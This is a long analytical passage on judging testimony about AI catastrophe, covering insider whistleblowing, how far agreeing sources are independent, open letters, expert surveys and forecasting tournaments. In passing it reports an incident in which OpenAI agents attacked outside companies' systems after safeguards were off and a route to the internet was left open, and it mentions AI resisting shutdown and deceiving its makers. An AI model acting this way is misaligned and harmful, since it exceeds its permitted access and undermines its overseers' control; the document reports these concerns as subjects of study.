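In 2024 many departing OpenAI employees had strong financial reasons not to criticise the company. Kelsey Piper's *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (2024) revealed that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise it. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed, and those who refused to sign risked losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project, refused, although he estimated that the equity made up about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI later promised not to take back anyone's vested equity, but Kokotajlo could not have counted on that when he refused. His refusal is therefore about as costly a signal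 as an employee can give, though it is evidence only of his sincerity.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six signed anonymously. The signatories pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report crimes, whereas many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal. They asked companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism, set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board and regulators, and not punish staff who go public after other routes have failed.

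Conditions have improved since then, though not everywhere. In The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, Karl Koch, a co-founder of the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), describes continuing retaliation and secrecy. AIWI lets insiders put concerns to independent experts anonymously and campaigns for companies to publish their internal whistleblowing policies. According to a news item in AIWI's *Press Coverage and Media Appearances*, OpenAI had partly or fully addressed eight of its 13 recommendations by January 2026.

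If every convinced employee in the earlier example would speak up, the ratio for one employee's silence would be 0.4/0.8, or 0.5, which would lower the listener's estimate from 2% to 1.0%. If contracts and fear of retaliation keep nine in ten of them from speaking, the ratio is 0.96 and the estimate falls only to 1.9%, as with the chip executive. The same restrictions make the few warnings that do get out more credible, because the people who gave them had more to lose.

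Silence may mean more at a company that tolerates dissent, because employees have less to lose by speaking out. Hubinger gave his estimate in public while still working at Anthropic, so speaking out there may be less risky than it once was at OpenAI. But silence can hide disagreement with a warning as well as agreement. Paddo was impressed that nobody senior at the companies said Coxon was wrong. An executive who disagreed with Coxon would have had to tell more than 100 million worried people not to worry, a few weeks before the company's shares went on sale.

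## How many independent sources there are

Hubinger, Marks and Benton backed Coxon within days of his statement, and six weeks earlier more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had signed a letter about the pace of AI development. Listeners will soon be nearly certain of a catastrophe if they treat each of these people as a separate witness, but will hardly change their minds if they think everyone is repeating the same few people.

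### Four warnings, or one warning repeated

Sources are independent when their errors have no common cause, so that one being wrong does not make the others more likely to be wrong. The likelihood ratios of independent sources multiply. A listener who starts with a 2% credence in catastrophe and hears one warning with a ratio of 3 ends at 5.8%. If three more independent people give equally good warnings, the combined ratio is 3 × 3 × 3 × 3, or 81, and the credence rises to about 62%. But if the other three only copied the first, the ratio is still 3 and the credence stays at 5.8%.

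Agreement also restores trust in the speakers. The table uses the earlier model, in which a source may be guessing. Trust starts at 50%, and an unreliable source has an even chance of giving the warning anyway.

| Independent warnings | Combined ratio | Credence in the claim | Trust in each speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2% | 50% |
| 1 | 3 | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| 2 | 9 | 16% | 10% |
| 3 | 27 | 36% | 24% |
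| 4 | 81 | 62% | 42% |
| 5 | 243 | 83% | 55% |

After the first warning, the listener's trust in the speaker falls to 3.8%, because a bad guess is a more likely explanation than a coming catastrophe. Bad guesses are a weaker explanation for four matching warnings, since four people guessing independently would all give the warning only one time in 16. After the fourth warning, trust in each speaker is back up to about 42%, and a fifth would raise it above its starting level. If the other speakers were copying the first, trust stays at 3.8%.

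Listeners rarely know whether speakers have copied one another, and even a slight suspicion of copying greatly weakens the evidence from their agreement. Someone who is 90% sure that the four speakers are independent, and thinks there is a 10% chance that three of them copied the first, should put the probability of catastrophe at about 20%, instead of the 62% they would reach if they were certain of independence. With an even chance of copying, the probability falls to 7.9%. When no catastrophe is coming, four independent speakers would all give false warnings in only 1 case in 256, while a speaker with three copyists would produce four false warnings in 1 case in 4. So if the warnings are false, the speakers' agreement is much more likely to come from copying than from coincidence.

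### Stories that are too odd not to be true

In *Testimony*, Bovens and Hartmann (2003) discuss the result that several independent witnesses can be more convincing when their story is less plausible to begin with. They call this "too-odd-not-to-be-true" reasoning.

Hartmann and Sprenger (2010), in *Bayesian Epistemology*, illustrate the value of independent sources with a police line-up. Suppose each witness has an even chance of being reliable, and an unreliable witness picks someone at random. If one witness picks suspect number 1 from a line-up of two, the listener should be 75% confident that number 1 is guilty. With a line-up of 100, the figure is only 50.5%, because number 1 was much less likely to be the culprit to start with. If a second witness, who has not spoken to the first, also picks number 1, confidence rises to 90% for the line-up of two and 99% for the line-up of 100. It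 ends up higher for the larger line-up because two random picks are much less likely to match among 100 people.

Odd details make agreement between sources more convincing when the sources would be unlikely to hit on them by accident. The bare warning that AI will kill everyone has no such details, and anyone could pick it up from films. If an unreliable source would give the warning 90% of the time, four independent warnings raise a credence of 2% only to 29%. If an unreliable source would make some more specific claim only 5% of the time, two independent reports of it raise a credence of 2% to 90%. Two engineers at different companies who separately described the same strange behaviour in their models would therefore provide very convincing evidence of that behaviour, though the behaviour might be only weak evidence about extinction.

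### Followers who add nothing

In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked whether a novice should side with the larger group when experts disagree. He imagined a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Each follower is right exactly as often as the guru, and so by one standard is just as reliable, but a novice who has heard the guru learns nothing more from the followers.

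Goldman proved this with Bayes' rule. When a second person agrees with a first, the listener should multiply the first person's likelihood ratio by

P(second agrees, if the first is right) / P(second agrees, if the first is wrong)

For a blind follower both probabilities are 1, so the ratio does not change. It also stays the same for someone who agrees with the guru 80% of the time, whether the guru is right or wrong, because 0.8/0.8 is 1. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". But a colleague who would agree 80% of the time if the guru were right and 40% of the time if the guru were wrong doubles a ratio of 3 to 6, and the listener who began at 2% ends at 10.9%.

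According to Goldman, a second person's agreement adds evidence if that person reached the conclusion by a separate route, such as a different experiment. It also adds evidence if they heard the first person's reasons, looked for objections the first person never considered, and agreed only after answering those objections. So a small group of independent thinkers can outweigh a large group of followers. Goldman would not tell a novice to believe creationists even if they outnumbered evolutionary scientists.

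Other philosophers think Goldman went too far. David Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that siding with the majority of experts is often a bad idea, but argues that Goldman's proof depends on an illegitimate assumption and that opinions can count for something without being independent. Jennifer Lackey made a related objection in 2013, which Barnett explains in *Belief Dependence* using a logic exam. Beth works out an answer and Chad copies it. If Chad checked Beth's working first, his answer is evidence that the working survived a check. Even if he only considered whether Beth was good at logic, his answer is evidence that someone who knows her thinks she is. Lackey calls this kind of reliance autonomous dependence, and thinks it is the least we should expect from a rational person. Someone who repeats an opinion without assessing it or its source adds no evidence, but in Lackey's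 view that is because such repetition is irrational, so no special rule about dependence is needed to explain it.

Much of this is compatible with Goldman, whose second route to useful agreement closely resembles Chad's checking. Barnett uses an example to show where a real disagreement remains. Suppose that millions of people judge the sex of chicks by how they strut, while Dawn judges by how they move their heads, and that both methods are right 90% of the time. Everyone applies their method perfectly and has good reason to trust it. The millions say that a particular chick is male, and Dawn says it is female. An onlooker should think the chances are about even, because the millions all rely on one method. They are as rational as Dawn, so irrationality can't explain why their numbers add no weight. Barnett concludes that an opinion adds nothing if you could have predicted it with certainty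 from the opinions you had already heard.

The chick example is the more worrying one for AI. Thousands of intelligent people may have carefully examined the same argument for catastrophe and accepted it. Their agreement is good evidence that the argument has no obvious flaw, but if it has a subtle flaw that careful readers tend to miss, they will all have missed it.

### What 1,100 signatures are worth

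Statisticians have a formula for the accuracy of overlapping opinions. Suppose *n* people estimate some quantity, and the average correlation between any two people's errors is *c*. If the errors were independent, they would tend to cancel, and the variance of the average would be 1/*n* of the variance of a single estimate. The shared part of the errors does not cancel, so the variance is (1 + (*n* − 1)*c*)/*n* instead. The average is then only as accurate as the average of this many independent estimates:

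effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*c*)

For 1,100 people and a correlation of 0.2, the effective number of independent sources is 1,100/220.8, or about 5. Recruiting another 1,100 people of the same kind would add almost nothing, because the effective number can never exceed 1 divided by the correlation, which is 5 here. With a correlation of 0.05, the 1,100 people count as about 20 independent sources, and with a correlation of 0.5, they count as about 2.

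The 0.2 is only an illustration. Nobody knows the real correlation between people's errors about AI catastrophe, because nobody knows what the errors are. Another limitation is that the formula applies to averaging numerical estimates, such as 1,100 people's p(doom) figures, and people who sign a letter don't give a figure. A listener also can't treat the signatories as five witnesses and multiply 3 by itself five times, because the letter's value as evidence depends on how likely it was to attract those signatures if no catastrophe were coming.

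The number of independent sources also depends on what people signed. The July 2026 letter "Pacing the Frontier", which the blogger thezvi reprints in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, does not mention extinction. It warns of a real risk that AI development will accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems", and asks only for the tools to pace that acceleration. thezvi, who supports the letter, thinks its wording is deliberately ambiguous so that people with different views of the danger could all sign. Nate Soares of MIRI complained about this ambiguity, pointing out that "emerging risks" could mean models that break into other companies' systems or machines that replace humanity.

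A GitHub user, akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied the public list on the day the letter appeared, when it had 1,134 signatories. Only 70 had left a comment, and their reasons varied widely:

- Swante Scholz of Google worried that his company was contributing to a race that makes existential risks "much more likely".
- Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not believe the current pace was dangerous yet, but wanted the option to slow down.
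- Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, and signed because a planned attempt would be better than a panicked one.

The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* concluded from such comments that signing did not mean agreement. The signatories do agree, though, that the world may need a way to slow down and does not have one. A listener can count all 1,134 as witnesses to that modest claim, but Hadfield's signature doesn't support Scholz's fear.

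Signing was also easier for some employees than for others. Amodei signed, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). thezvi reproduces a count, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, in which 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, against 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. People at Anthropic may have seen more alarming things. But worried people may also prefer to work there, and it is easy to sign a letter that your chief executive has signed. If either of the last two explanations accounts for the gap, many of the Anthropic signatures have a common cause other than the danger.

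The best-known earlier statement is more relevant to catastrophe. In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a single sentence saying that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war (quoted in *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*). Hinton, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed it. The sentence gives no probability or date, so a person who put the risk at 1% could sign it as sincerely as one who put it at 50%.

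A third statement, in October 2025, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it is safe. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates, religious leaders, and politicians from the left and the right. Their variety is good evidence of political support but weaker evidence about the technology, since a religious leader who fears superintelligence has probably relied on the scientists who signed the same statement. Some people have signed more than one of these statements, so adding up the totals counts them more than once.

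### How the warnings depend on one another

Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2025), in *The problem of dependency*, distinguish three reasons why sources might agree without being independent. They may have used the same evidence, talked to one another, or had the same training, and all three are true of people who warn about AI.

Many of the people giving testimony know the same few texts. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and the writings of Yudkowsky and his colleagues at MIRI set out most of the arguments for expecting catastrophe before today's AI systems existed. Many also rely on the same recent events. Amodei's essay, Coxon's interview and MIRI's review of the summer all mention the same attack by OpenAI agents on outside companies.

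They also have some of the same funders. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* describes how wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade on non-profit groups and grants. This created a supply of people who went on to work in AI companies, universities, think tanks and the US government. Two of the most influential donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, were also early investors in Anthropic. A company researcher, a professor and a government adviser who all give the same warning may therefore owe their careers to the same donors. This doesn't mean anyone paid them to give it. Funders usually look for people who already share their concerns, and the grants give those people time, colleagues and a platform. But the grants would have increased the number of worried experts whether or not the worry was justified,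 so the number alone is weak evidence.

Shared money can also make people understate the danger. Kokotajlo told the newspaper that many people in AI safety risk being "too cozy with AI companies" and too reluctant to propose anything that would badly hurt those companies.

Paid outreach is the clearest example of sources that aren't independent. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the superintelligence statement, has funded 30 projects to produce material about AI safety. An eight-week fellowship in Berkeley required experienced video makers to devote 60% of their output to AI's effects on society. ControlAI, a British campaign group, sponsored an episode of the YouTube programme SciShow that had 1.8 million views. Its presenter, Hank Green, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us". A viewer who took the episode as Green's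 independent endorsement of ControlAI's fears would have wrongly counted him as another source who shares them.

One public relations firm allegedly booked interviews for both Coxon and Soares, which raises a similar problem. If so, the shared publicist would explain why a listener heard both men in the same week, but not why they hold their views, and Soares had held his for years. The timing of the interviews would therefore be no evidence that two people had just reached the same conclusion. The firm would also have had no reason to book anyone who disagreed, so the agreement among its guests would be no evidence of what people in general think.

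### The conversions of Hinton and Bengio

Hinton and Bengio are harder to dismiss as followers. Both helped invent the methods behind today's AI, and both had heard warnings about it for years without being persuaded. In 2023 Hinton said he used to think AI more intelligent than people was 30 to 50 years away and no longer did. Bengio changed his mind at about the same time, after the release of ChatGPT. Their agreement is valuable by Goldman's test because they had shown they would not agree automatically. Both also had reason to resist the conclusion, because it casts doubt on the benefits of their life's work.

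Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio count as fewer than two independent witnesses. They have been colleagues for decades and were reacting to the same few systems, so if ChatGPT gave one of them an exaggerated idea of how fast AI would progress, it probably did the same to the other. But their background did not make their fears inevitable. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with them for the same line of research, saw the same systems and rejects those fears.

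The fame of people like Geoffrey Hinton has made later warnings less independent. Many people now cite Hinton as a reason to worry, and those who sign a letter because he did provide no further evidence about the technology. A listener who has already taken his opinion into account should give extra weight to people who cite him only if they have examined his reasons.

### Whether Coxon's colleagues corroborated him

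Axios described the September 2026 posts as three Anthropic researchers going public together. Whether they count as three independent witnesses depends on which of Coxon's claims the listener is weighing.

Hubinger is an independent second witness to what people at Anthropic believe, because he knows his own views without relying on Coxon. He would have been much less likely to write "we really do" if Coxon had made the belief up. Marks and Benton are further witnesses of the same kind. But a handful of safety researchers can't establish what thousands of employees think.

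On the state of alignment, which is Hubinger's field and not Coxon's, if either man was relying on the other's knowledge, it was Coxon.

The two men have much more in common on extinction itself. They worked for the same company, saw the same incidents and knew the same arguments, and Hubinger had been a researcher at MIRI before he joined Anthropic. Both their names are on akrolsmir's copy of the July letter, so anyone who took that letter into account had already counted them once as people worried about the pace of AI. A listener who knew Hubinger's history could have predicted his agreement, so by Barnett's test it adds little. People who had assumed that a senior employee would deny everything learned more from it, but mainly about Anthropic.

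A listener might fairly give Coxon's warning a likelihood ratio of 3 and his colleagues' agreement about extinction a further 1.5, which would raise the listener's probability from 2% to 8.4%. Treating the four researchers as independent, with a ratio of 3 each, would raise it to 62%.

### Counting the sceptics

Sceptics repeat one another as well. Ball's articles draw on Bender and Stilgoe, so a reader of all three needs to know whether Ball checked their reasoning or only reported it. Sacks advised the president who called the danger a hoax. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that super PACs with money from Meta, OpenAI and Trump's allies in the technology industry have attacked AI safety groups as "doomers", and that Sacks has launched his own super PAC. Politicians who dismiss the danger in the same words may share donors or a briefing.

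The newspaper also states that most AI experts in universities and industry see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the whole species. It doesn't name these experts or say how anyone counted them. A reader can't tell whether they reached this view separately, and should be as cautious about it as about a long list of signatures. (Properly conducted surveys of experts are better evidence, and need separate treatment.)

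Sceptics who disagree about why AI is safe may be partly independent sources. Some think that present methods will never produce anything very intelligent, while others expect powerful systems that people can control. An error in one of these arguments need not affect the other. But the arguments also compete, because evidence that AI is becoming powerful supports the second only by refuting the first. That evidence is plentiful in 2026, so a listener who counted both groups a few years ago should now give the first much less weight. The same check works on people who predict catastrophe, since some fear systems that deceive their makers and others fear people who misuse AI.

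### Whether listeners notice

Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019), in *The Illusion of Consensus*, tested whether people distinguish several sources from one source repeated. In each of five experiments, 240 Americans recruited online read short invented texts. In the first experiment, one group read four articles predicting that Japan's economy would improve, each citing a different expert, and one predicting that it would not. A second group read the same mix, but all four optimistic articles cited the same expert. A third group read one article on each side. Everyone then rated, from 0 to 100, how much they agreed with the optimistic view.

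This table gives the number of points that the four agreeing texts added, compared with reading one text on each side.

| Experiment | Four different sources | One source cited four times |
|---|---|---|
| News articles about Japan's economy | +15 | +13 |
| Student essays about a Swedish tax | +12 | +11 |
| News articles, with participants asked to identify the sources first | +14 | +11 |
| News articles, counting only participants who had said that separate sources are more believable | +20 | +14 |
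| Reports of a bear at a school | +23 | +4 |

In the first four experiments, the repeated expert was about as persuasive as four separate ones, and the small differences could have been due to chance. Participants noticed the repetition, since most could pick out the experts' names afterwards. Half of those in the fourth experiment had said beforehand that separate sources would be more believable.

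The bear sighting was the exception, because people understood that four articles quoting the one student who saw the bear are worth little more than one article. Yousif and colleagues suggest that people are most prone to mistake repetition for independent evidence when a claim is hard to check. If so, people will be fairly good at noticing that ten news stories about an escaped AI model come from one company announcement, but bad at noticing that ten forecasts of extinction, or ten dismissals of the risk, come from one argument.

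The participants may have been more sensible than they seem. The researchers acknowledge that someone could reasonably think four students cited the same source because it was the most convincing, which is Lackey's point about Chad. Saoirse Connor Desai, Belinda Xie and Brett Hayes found another explanation in 2022. They reproduced the illusion when participants could not tell whether the experts were independent, but when that independence was made clear, participants gave more weight to separate sources. People may therefore undervalue real independence as well as overvalue repetition. However, the economists Benjamin Enke and Florian Zimmermann found in 2019 that many people counted overlapping information twice even when they could earn money by being accurate.

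People seem to cope better with shared training. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch (2018), in *Partial source dependence and reliability revision*, asked 100 people how likely the British stock market was to crash within six months. The average answer was 29%. Participants then read, one after another, that three economists were completely certain of a crash. Their trust in the first economist dipped and then recovered, and their average estimate rose to 65%.

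The researchers then revealed that all three economists had studied at the same school and used the same models. The estimate fell to 55% when they described the school as excellent, and to 32%, almost back to where it began, when they described it as sloppy and out of date. The first drop is better evidence that people care about dependence, because training at an excellent school should make an economist more credible. The second drop also reflects the news that the economists were badly trained. The study used only two scenarios, and every participant saw both descriptions of the school, which may have encouraged them to treat the two differently.

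The school's reputation matters just as much outside the laboratory. If two listeners learn that several people warning about AI came to the subject through MIRI's writings, both should count fewer independent sources, but the one who thinks MIRI reasons well will still end up more worried than the one who thinks it reasons badly. Pilditch and colleagues warn that current Bayesian methods cannot calculate the right answer for either listener when the sources also talk to one another.

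## Who is an expert on AI catastrophe, and how past forecasts turned out

An outsider can seldom tell whether a school of thought such as MIRI's reasons well, because the people who know it best belong to it or to a rival. Goldman wrote his 2001 paper, the source of the guru example, about this kind of problem. He asked how a novice can choose between two experts who contradict each other, and suggested five things to look at:

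1. the arguments each expert gives, and how well each answers the other's objections;
2. whether other experts agree;
3. what people who know the field think of each expert, including the degrees and prizes they have awarded;
4. each expert's interests and biases;
5. each expert's record of being right.

Agreement among experts adds little evidence when they have followed one another, and an expert's strong personal stake can make their statement almost worthless. Arguments are the most direct evidence, but novices can follow only part of them. They can still notice when one expert answers every objection and the other doesn't, though Goldman admitted that this may only show who is better at debating.

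Goldman thought track records were the most promising way for novices to judge experts. Most people can't follow the calculations behind an eclipse prediction, but anyone in the right place at the right time can see whether the eclipse happens. After enough correct predictions, a novice has good reason to trust astronomers about eclipses without learning any astronomy.

Credentials are a less reliable guide to forecasts about AI than people expect. Ball reports that Sanders told the BBC's Newsnight you would have to be a "moron" not to listen when the experts are worried, and cited Hinton's Nobel Prize. But the prize committee did not assess Hinton's forecasts, and LeCun has similar credentials. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, cites LeCun as putting the chance of an existential catastrophe at effectively zero, and another computer scientist, Roman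 Yampolskiy, as putting it at 99%. Optimists also make forecasts outside their expertise. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, another Nobel laureate, forecasts that AI could eliminate all disease in a decade or so. Ball says this leaves people who develop drugs staring into the distance.

### Different experts for different parts of the claim

Credentials are more useful once the listener has divided the warning into its separate claims. The prediction that AI will kill everyone within ten years depends on several, and different people are experts on each.

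| Part of the warning | Who knows most about it | When they find out they were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Staff at AI companies fear a catastrophe | The staff | Within days, if colleagues deny it |
| Models can, or soon will, do dangerous things | Engineers and outside testers | Within months, as new models appear |
| Companies will fail to control much more capable systems | Alignment researchers | Only partly, from tests on weaker systems |
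| Loss of control will lead to mass death | Specialists in computer security, disease, weapons and government | Not yet, except from small incidents |

The last column matters because people need feedback to become good judges. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded in 2009 that an expert's intuition deserves trust only if the subject has stable patterns and the expert has had long practice with clear feedback. Chess players meet both conditions, but nobody has had that kind of practice at forecasting extinction.

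Ball thought Coxon's scenario needed no inside knowledge, and he is equally unimpressed by Hubinger's figure of more than 10%, which he says seems "plucked out of thin air". Suppose, for illustration, that someone in Hubinger's job reached 11% by multiplying three numbers: a 90% chance that companies build superintelligence within ten years, a 50% chance that they fail to control it, and a 25% chance that this kills everyone. That person would be a leading authority on whether companies can control superintelligence, but would have no special knowledge of whether losing control would kill everyone. If a listener kept the first two numbers but took the third from specialists in pandemics and war who thought it was nearer 4%, the overall estimate would fall to 1.8%. The specialists might be wrong too, since all their experience is of human enemies.

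Breaking up the claim also helps when judging incidents. Ball cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who points out that during the attack by OpenAI's agents, the safeguards that normally prevent hacking were off and the engineers had accidentally left the model a route to the internet. A security specialist can check this without having an opinion about superintelligence. If Mitchell is right, the incident is weaker evidence that AI can escape from a careful company, but stronger evidence that AI companies aren't always careful.

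### What surveys of AI researchers found

Coxon and Hubinger chose to speak, and reporters chose to quote them. A survey can correct for this selection by asking everyone in a defined group the same question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) suggests how large the correction might be. People who came to an event at Harvard University put the probability of AI causing human extinction or severe disempowerment at about 50%. AI researchers had given a median of 5% to a very similar question in 2023. The slight difference in wording and the advances in AI since then may explain part of the gap, but people who attend an event about AI risk are also likely to be worried already.

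The 5% figure comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Grace, Stewart and colleagues. In October 2023 they wrote to everyone they could reach who had published in any of six leading AI venues the year before, and 2,778 people (15%) responded. Almost every respondent answered one of three versions of a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

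| Cause named in the question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high answers. A respondent could also give a high answer without expecting anyone to die, since permanent disempowerment also counted.

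The second row gives a reason to doubt these numbers. The median for the second outcome is twice as high as for the first, but the second can't be more probable, because if people lose control of advanced AI and die out, then AI advances have caused their extinction. Grace and colleagues assigned the versions of the question at random and found the same pattern in 2022, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The phrase "inability to control" probably made respondents think of a particular story, and people often find a specific story more believable than a vague possibility.

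Wording had an even larger effect on dates. Respondents gave machines an even chance of outperforming humans at every *task* by 2047, but of being able to take over every *occupation* only by 2116. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that such effects count against the accuracy of the forecasts, and that their respondents are experts on AI but not, as far as anyone knows, on forecasting. In a related study they cite, college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed almost a millionfold depending on how the researchers asked.

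Public criticism of the survey includes Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. One concern is that worried researchers may have been more willing to reply. Grace responds in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", that respondents were paid, and that about 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. Her best evidence is that respondents who had thought little or very little about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%.

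This is a good reply to the charge that campaigners produced the result, but it also weakens the result as expert testimony, because many of the people behind the 5% had hardly considered the question. The survey does refute the idea that nobody who works in AI is worried, which is what Grace uses it for. AI Impacts ran another wave in 2024 but listed the results as "coming soon", so the published figures describe opinion in 2023.

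Field ran a much smaller survey on why experts disagree. Of the 1,090 people invited, 111 responded, most of them academics. Among respondents, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated.

Field also asked respondents how well they knew some concepts from AI safety research. One was instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as not being switched off. Only 21% knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. Another was scalable oversight, or methods of supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors. Among respondents who knew this concept, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

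Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it, but the evidence is thin. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. The worry could also come first, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. Respondents read a short article during the survey, in most cases a warning about AI or technology, and their opinions barely changed. Only about ten respondents were safety researchers, and most of those came from the fellowship that funded the study. The most worried respondents knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning, so each camp seems to know its own subject best.

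### A panel of experts and forecasters in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute, a research group, surveys a standing panel of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", who have unusually accurate records from earlier forecasting contests. In a wave that closed on 10 June 2026, it asked about an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave these probabilities:

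| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans | 1% | 5% | 10% |

For a listener who thinks the two scenarios are equally likely, this works out to about 6% by 2100. These figures are for mass death, so they can't be compared directly with Grace's 5%, which also covers loss of control without deaths. On one question, superforecasters were more pessimistic than the experts. They gave a 70% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in a single event by 2050, compared with 62% from the experts and 35% from the public.

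The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the panel's forecasts of when most of its members would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. The median expert gives an 80% chance that this happens before 2100 and, if it does, an even chance that it happens by 2050. Someone who expects artificial general intelligence in 2035, but expects the other panellists to take years to admit it, should give a later date. Comments on the institute's *Introducing LEAP* show that it had already revised its report on the panel's first wave because of confusion over a question of this kind.

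*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the great majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. That is less reassuring because AI is quickly catching up with the panel's forecasts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 survey, the median expert expected that by the end of the year the best model would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. When the survey opened in April, the best model's figure was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the testing group METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

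Researchers have also revised forecasts to later dates. In the journal version of the 2023 survey, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) compare forecasts for 18 tasks with those researchers gave in 2016. The expected dates had moved later for 15 of them.

A survey avoids hearing only from people who volunteer, but even thousands of respondents can't supply feedback that none of them has had. The respondents have also heard the public warnings, so a listener who adopts their 10% and then raises it because of Hubinger is partly counting the same evidence twice, unless Hubinger knows something they didn't.

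### The tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was an attempt to get better forecasts by making people argue. From June to October 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on various threats to humanity wrote forecasts, defended them in teams and tried to persuade one another, with rewards for accuracy and for good explanations. Rose Hadshar gives the median forecasts for AI by 2100:

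| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe killing more than 10% of people | 2.13% | 12% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |

The experts thought extinction about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion did not much change either side's views. One possible reason is that each side saw the other as the wrong kind of expert. The superforecasters had good records, mainly on short-term political and economic questions, and the experts knew more about AI.

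By 2025, outcomes were known for 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, including four on AI. Three were about benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (understanding long texts). The fourth was about when AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcome, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025).

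| Result | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts ÷ superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. The last column gives the likelihood ratio, which compares how strongly each group expected what happened. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts' view of AI progress. But the four results are not independent, because they all reflect the same surprise at how quickly language models improved. Counting them as one surprise gives a ratio nearer 3 to 1.

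The machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt had found something similar in forecasts of benchmark scores from 2021 to 2023. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), both AI experts and superforecasters guessed too low. Machine learning researchers had improved by the second year, but superforecasters still underestimated progress. The experts' benchmark forecasts were wrong because they were too low, which is worth knowing when reading the claim in the standfirst of Ball's article that the AI industry's predictions have mostly failed.

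Across all the questions with known answers, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both groups were far too optimistic about green technology. For example, superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple formula that continued the existing trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, which is a reason to give the panel's median more weight than any one panellist's number.

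### Whether accuracy on progress carries over to catastrophe

The experts' accuracy about AI progress does not show that they are right about extinction. The institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of long-term risk. The most accurate forecasters were about as worried as the others.

This means that a listener can't pick a side by finding out which one the best short-term forecasters favor. It doesn't prove that skill at short-term forecasting is no help in estimating the risk of extinction, because nobody knows which of those estimates were right. Most of the 38 questions also had nothing to do with AI.

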